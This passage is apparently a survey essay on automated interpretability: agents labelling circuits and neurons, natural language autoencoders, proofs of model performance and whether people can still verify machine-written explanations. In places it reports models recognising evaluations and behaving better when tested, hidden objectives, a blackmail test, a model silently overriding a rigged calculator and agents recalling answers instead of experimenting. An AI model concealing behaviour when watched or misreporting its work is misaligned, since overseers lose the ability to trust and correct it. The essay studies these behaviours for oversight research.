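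| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The machine-made groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. Results varied a lot between runs, so the score could help an analyst choose the best of several groupings.

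The test does not score the descriptions, so an agent that correctly grouped the three Name Movers but described them as detecting verbs would lose no points. An agent could also score well by recalling a grouping from a paper. The test covers only attention heads, and two heads may look alike just because the output depends little on either.

### Testing agents on unfamiliar circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided the recall problem by using small transformers that Gupta and colleagues had trained to contain known circuits. They left out the two IOI cases because an agent might remember the answer. The remaining 84 circuits have 163 parts, and each part's true role is known from the program that defines its circuit.

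The HyVE agent observes a part of the circuit, forms a hypothesis about what it does and tests the hypothesis by intervening on that part. If the test fails, HyVE tries another hypothesis, up to three in all. It then writes a description of the part, chooses one of five role tags and infers what the whole circuit does. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the lower of their two scores was used. On a sample, these scores agreed well with human ratings (κ of 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks).

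| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | – |

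The role tags are fairly easy to guess. Three of the five apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads, so always choosing the most common tag for each type of part would be right 64% of the time. The written descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came when the models tested those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Common mistakes included arrays of the wrong shape, misused software functions and token positions that were off by one. Claude's code usually worked, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

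One circuit calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. The agent claimed that this head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. That can't be right, because the average would then be close to 1 whatever the true share. The agent tested its claim by removing the head and checking whether the output changed, which could show that the head mattered but not how it worked.

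Correctly identifying a circuit's task is also weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same Claude model as HyVE. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, on 77% of circuits, but it intervened on the model containing the circuit in only 15 cases. For four circuits, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading that model.

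The team then tried HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had scored highest on descriptions in the main benchmark. Gemini often described a part as causing the answer just because the part's output pointed towards that answer. In this circuit, the output of the last MLP layer points strongly towards the right answer, but removing that layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

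Testing changed Claude's description of head 16.1. Claude first described the head as the main carrier of the third number, but removing it didn't lower accuracy, so Claude revised the description to a backup for two other heads. When the researchers checked this themselves, removing those two heads left accuracy at 41%, and then removing 16.1 as well cut it to 12%.

### Four tests of neuron descriptions

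In November, the interpretability company Goodfire applied agents to single neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", the different jobs that a neuron does. Research agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in four ways:

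- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification.** This test concerned a neuron's separate modes. One neuron responds to Colorado but also has a rare "Tornado" mode, which a description based on typical examples could easily miss.
- **Simulation.** The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
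- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text. The text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Suppose that removing a neuron raises the model's error by 0.10 and that the best possible replacement would undo 0.08 of this increase. A simulation score of 73% means that the predicted values undo 73% of that 0.08, or about 0.058.

The simulation result is the most useful of these for circuit analysis because it measures the effect on the model, not just the match with the neuron's activations. But it covers only strong activations, where the team found descriptions most precise. The detection result has the weakness EleutherAI identified, which is that random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. Input synthesis shows that a description covers something that activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything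 that does. How far these results make neurons legible in general is disputed.

### Labelling whole attribution graphs

Labelling an attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature, then sort the descriptions into supernodes (groups of features with similar roles). This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

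The method was tested on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of the graphs, it found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

They also compared its supernodes with ones made by people. A judge model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for machine-made supernodes of similar size and 67% for human-made ones. This comparison favours the machine, which had grouped the features using the same kind of descriptions that the judge read. When the judge had to recognise text that activated the features, it succeeded 82% of the time for both.

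The method ignores where a feature occurs in the prompt and how features affect each other. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The method may be more useful for choosing which graphs people should read. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs, had another model pick the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the graph. For each neuron in a circuit, the system measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next word. It then groups neurons with similar profiles and writes separate descriptions of their inputs and outputs. On the Dallas example, the system's input descriptions predicted the measurements about as well as an expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and its output descriptions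 predicted them better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). The system had an advantage because the team kept the best of its 20 attempts, judged by the same score.

The team then tested the labels by removing whole groups, and both results fit the labels. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer.

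Another label was less helpful. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice, and removing a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful answers completely. They concluded that the group was probably responsible for following instructions in general, so the label described the context in which they had studied the group rather than its wider function.

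Short titles for groups of neurons need particular care. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) points out that Transluce's system for describing neurons uses a simulator to score each neuron's description but does not test the title that summarises a group.

Agents can also follow a graph's edges to answer questions directly, such as whether a prediction relies on irrelevant features. Tan, Kabir and colleagues describe such a system in *Circuit Oracle*. On three tasks, it matched or beat methods that don't use the graph. A correct answer is useful, but it doesn't show that every label used to reach it was right.

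### Deciding whether to accept a label

An analyst can use the following procedure to accept, narrow or reject a machine-written label:

1. **Split the label into claims that could be false.** Separate what activates the part, what it writes, where this happens and which other parts it depends on.
2. **Check for recall and guessing.** Ask the same model to describe the part without any experimental results. If its answer is just as good, agreement with a published role counts for little.
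3. **Test new text, including near misses.** Use weak activations as well as strong ones, and text that activates similar parts. For a head, count how often the claimed attention pattern occurs.
4. **Intervene on the part.** Predict the change in the output before patching. If nothing changes, remove possible backups and try again before concluding that the part has no role.
5. **Compare the score with a simple baseline.** Score a label from another part of the same type, or the most common label for that type. A judge model's scores also need checking against human ratings on a sample.
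6. **Read the record of the experiments.** Confirm that the code ran and that each experiment could have refuted the claim. Treat a hypothesis that the agent never managed to test as unsupported.
7. **Keep only the claims that passed, and state the prompts they cover.** If two different descriptions do equally well on different text, keep both.

The agent's label for head 9.9 would pass only in part. Wang and colleagues' test of the head's weights supports the label's first claim, that the head promotes a name, so "copies the name it attends to" is acceptable. Their path patching counts against the second claim, that the head works out who the recipient is. When they altered the S-Inhibition Heads' signal, head 9.9 attended more to the subject, so the choice between the names depends on those earlier heads. The agent couldn't have found this because its tools reported how a patch changed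 the output but not how it changed another head's attention.

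## Whether people can still check the explanations

The agent's label for head 9.9 was half right, and the only reason anyone can tell which half is that Wang and colleagues had already studied the head by hand. Most parts of larger models have no such record. If machines find the circuits and other machines explain them, people may end up with explanations that they can read but have no practical way to check. The argument for this concern has four steps:

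1. Circuits for real behaviour are too large for a person to read.
2. People therefore need summaries, and only other models can write enough of them.
3. Each layer of searching, labelling and summarising adds errors.
4. People end up checking the summaries instead of the model.

In the impact statement of the ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues discussed the risks of more capable AI systems and misuse, but did not raise this concern. They expected the tool to make networks easier to interpret. They also argued that describing the many behaviours of large models by hand would take a prohibitive amount of specialised labour, so returning to manual work is not an obvious solution.

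### How much there is to read

To understand a circuit, a person has to consider how its edges interact, because the effect of cutting one edge often depends on which others remain, as with the backup heads in the IOI circuit. A circuit with *n* edges has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. The 68 edges that ACDC kept for the year-comparison task make 2,278 pairs, and the 1,041 edges of the human-made IOI circuit make 541,320. At ten seconds a pair, checking every pair would take a little over six hours for the year-comparison circuit and about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work, for the IOI circuit.

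Most pairs of parts in a circuit barely interact, and people group the parts that seem to do the same job instead of examining every pair. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes, which leaves 21 pairs of classes to consider. But the reader then has to trust the grouping, and these published groups fitted the measurements only loosely in the weight-swapping test by Haklay and colleagues (a silhouette score of 0.21).

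With attribution graphs, the grouping itself is slow. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, each explained prompt takes 12 hours of work. Both figures are rough estimates from people who built the tool, and a newcomer would presumably need longer.

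Larger circuits have far too many pairs of edges for people to check each one. On subject–verb agreement, where the model only chooses between two forms of a verb, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to pass 80% faithfulness. Those edges form about 5 billion pairs. Most published circuits also explain only a single next token, whereas a model that writes a page of code makes hundreds of such predictions, each depending on the ones before.

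### Whether the errors build up

Language models can write the missing summaries cheaply, but each summary depends on four earlier results: the search that found the parts, the features or neurons that represent them, the label for each one, and the grouping. If each result had a 90% chance of being right and nothing caught the mistakes, the summary would be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Nobody knows the real figures, and the published scores can't supply them because a faithfulness score and a judge's mark for a description measure different things.

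An experiment on the original model tests the conclusion directly, so it can catch mistakes made in the steps that led to it. In the Dallas example, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento". This supported the two-step account even though the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly.

A label can pass an experimental test and still be incomplete. Removing the "urgent medication reminders" neurons had the effect on Llama that their label suggested, but the label probably missed the group's wider function.

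Whether people check the model or only the summaries therefore depends on what they read. Patel and colleagues had a model pick ten of their 1,000 labelled graphs. Anyone with the time could still have opened the other 990, but a person who reads only the ten can't tell what the selecting model overlooked.

### Three things people could lose

People have already lost the ability to read everything, as the circuit sizes and working hours show. Better grouping can partly restore it.

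Losing independent access to the evidence would be more serious, because someone who reads only model-written text can't notice an error repeated throughout it. Haklay and colleagues detected Claude's recall of the IOI circuit only because they could run a separate test instead of relying on the agent's reports. Outsiders can check less when the model is closed. For example, Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so other researchers can't repeat an intervention on Claude.

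Researchers may get worse at checking explanations as they rely more on agents, but this is a conjecture. The reasoning is that researchers learned to distrust their tools by doing tedious work. For example, Wang and colleagues found that average values can hide the Duplicate Token Heads because they investigated an odd result. Someone who has only read finished reports may never develop that suspicion. This is plausible, but skill could also improve, since newcomers can try many more experiments when each one takes less work. Settling the question would require measuring how well researchers catch planted errors before and after they come to rely on agents.

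*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people can achieve with interpretability tools. Four teams tried to find the hidden goal that a model had been trained to pursue. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The experiment did not test circuits in particular, and four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference. Still, the result fits the view that access to evidence beyond the model's messages matters a great deal.

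### Measuring whether understanding shortens the check

An explanation that is pleasant to read may not make checking any quicker. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure whether it does. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a list, then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy was at least a certain figure.

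The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. At the other extreme, a proof that uses no computation can only guarantee an accuracy of at least zero.

Knowing how these models work makes shorter proofs possible. They attend more strongly to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. A proof can use this by checking from the weights how reliably attention favours the larger of two numbers and how reliably the copied number becomes the output. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, or more slowly, instead of with the fourth power. The guarantee is looser, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything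 it doesn't check.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to it gave tighter guarantees. An analyst could therefore score an explanation by how much it shortens the proof of a given guarantee.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern to exploit. Suppose an explanation simplifies ten steps, and each simplification changes the right answer's lead by up to 0.2. In practice, the errors mostly cancel and the total change is perhaps 0.6, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 2.0. If the right answer leads by 1.5, the proof fails even though the model is right. This is a precise version of the worry that each layer adds error, and the problem would be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers.

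A simple program can check a proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. This would help a great deal if proofs ever worked at that scale. But Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length in computation, so even a short proof may be more than a person can follow.

### Plain English that is hard to verify

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a vector *h* from the residual stream and writes a few paragraphs of text, *z*. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

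‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average vector. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 and guessing the average gives an error of 1.0, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable because both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages leading up to each vector, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the score kept rising. The team checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary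 meaning of the words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the method with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which "trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Anyone can understand an explanation suggesting that Claude is planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", but understanding it is not enough to know whether to believe it.

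The explanations often include false statements about the text that the model has just read, and the rate of these stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. A false statement can still help the reconstructor by indicating the right subject. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that the passage doesn't mention. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

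A reader can catch these errors by looking at the passage. Claims about what the model believes are the ones people most want to read, but they are the hardest to check because there is no passage to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on false claims don't extend to claims of this kind.

They approached the problem indirectly, through the question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is taking a test. They changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower the suspicion, then checked whether the explanations changed accordingly:

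- **Tests and real use.** Explanations showed awareness of testing on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it. The figure for ordinary Claude.ai conversations was under 1%.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector that represents being tested raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the awareness.
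- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the measured awareness or left it the same.

These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real. The team doesn't treat the percentages as literal frequencies, and a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail shows why. Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations mentioned this suspicion less often than Claude did. This is partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Explanations that don't mention suspicion are therefore weak evidence that Claude suspects nothing.

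In an automated version of the hidden-goal test, an agent with the explanations found the root cause of the model's odd behaviour 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Agents with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. But the verbaliser begins as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may be drawing on what that model learned in training rather than on the vector it was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this reading. This possibility matters to someone who wants to know what the model computed at that point, though hardly to an auditor looking for a hidden goal. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from a later layer described particular quirks of the model but not the motive behind them.

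Even explanations in plain English can take a long time to read. At 300 tokens each, explanations for every token of a 1,000-token answer would total around 225,000 words, or 15 hours of reading. So the team had other models do most of the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out and judged the factual claims, and a model grader decided whether each explanation showed awareness of a test.

### How far researchers expect to get

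Since 2025, several prominent researchers have concluded, for different reasons, that a complete explanation of how a large model works is out of reach, or at least not worth waiting for.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large model, which can contain terabytes of numbers, may have no description short enough for a person to grasp, much as nobody can reduce the weather or a brain to a few simple mechanisms. They would rather study patterns spread across many neurons than build up from small parts. This is a serious objection to explaining a whole model, but it has less force against explaining one behaviour, which may use only a small part of the network.

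In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering to practical tasks. The authors of Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, include Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, and Kramár, who led the work on AtP\*. They give several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off:

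- Models spread concepts across neurons and layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models compensate when researchers remove a part, which muddies the results of interventions.
- Important behaviour now involves long reasoning, many turns and the use of tools.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their main example of the practical alternative from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for "this is a test", derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood very little about the mechanism, and more elaborate vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues admit that it is hard to show that such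 a change comes from removing the model's suspicion and not from a side effect of the intervention. Practical work is therefore also hard to check, although the problem is narrower.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supports continuing reverse-engineering as one bet among several, judged by what it achieves on real tasks. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin put Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". One commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps.

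Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from fully explaining mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that investigators need to know why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Turning a model's internal numerical values into text has proved easier than fully explaining the mechanisms, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

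In October 2026, Cammarata argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped start the study of circuits in image models, now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons. When he re-examined it, he found nothing in the network that read the car feature back out. He also retrained an old image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

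Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs are offshoots of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weight an auditor gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

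Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about whole models even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because a million clear explanations of single neurons would still not be a short account of the model. In a 1,000-neuron circuit, 2% to 4% would mean 20 to 40 unexplained neurons, assuming the circuit's neurons are typical, and the reader would still have to work out how the other 960 or more combine. Cammarata expects agents to do this by running experiments on a large scale. Legible neurons would not reduce the number of claims the agents make, but they would make those claims easier to spot-check, because a person could look at a real part of the model instead of a feature from a second network.

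### Keeping the explanations checkable

The most useful safeguard is to write down a prediction before running the experiment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend this as a test of understanding, and suggest predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behaviour. How much a correct prediction counts depends on how likely it was to come true anyway. For the Dallas example, with invented probabilities:

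| Prediction | Chance if the account is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer will change | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| The answer will be another state's capital | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| The answer will be "Sacramento" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 |

Most interventions change the answer somehow, so correctly predicting only that it will change is almost no evidence for an explanation. Predictions can also test plain-English explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of Claude's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the original and edited texts back into vectors and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, though the new lines were sometimes awkward. In another test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made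 the model choose odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the new answer.

A fair test would also give the same prediction task to people who haven't seen the explanation. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of their extra-name prompts without knowing the IOI circuit. If people who have seen the circuit predict no better than people who haven't, it has not helped them understand the behaviour.

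Checking a random sample by hand takes the least work of any way to keep people involved, because the sample size doesn't depend on how many labels there are. If a person checks 60 random labels and finds no errors, the true error rate is very likely below 5%, whether the system wrote 1,000 labels or 30 million. Rare errors may be the ones that matter, but ruling them out takes far more checks. Showing that the error rate is very likely below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks without a single error. The checker must also look at the underlying activations or experiments, since someone who only rereads the summary would miss the same mistakes.

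In the work on natural language autoencoders, two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model grader on 97%. This doesn't show that the grader is good enough, because it marks a whole transcript as aware if any one of 50 explanations seems so. If it wrongly flagged 1% of explanations at random, it would flag about 40% of transcripts. But it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, so its false alarms there must be rarer than about 1 in 5,000 explanations. For the hidden-goal test, the authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the model agreed with them. Agreement on those reports therefore doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, and a fresh sample would have been a better check.

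A second method is a useful check on an explanation when the two methods are likely to fail for different reasons. Two methods that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if they share the same weakness. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The plain-English explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active on the original problem.

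In another case, the model answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. This is stronger confirmation than agreement between two tools, because it comes from outside the model. Independent evidence also matters because a model that writes explanations could deliberately mislead its readers, and only evidence it doesn't control would reveal this.

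The remaining option is to build models that are easier to check. Weight-sparse models have the clearest circuits, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the largest models. If Cammarata's result for image networks carried over to language models, ordinary changes to the architecture could make neurons easier to interpret without requiring larger models or more training data.
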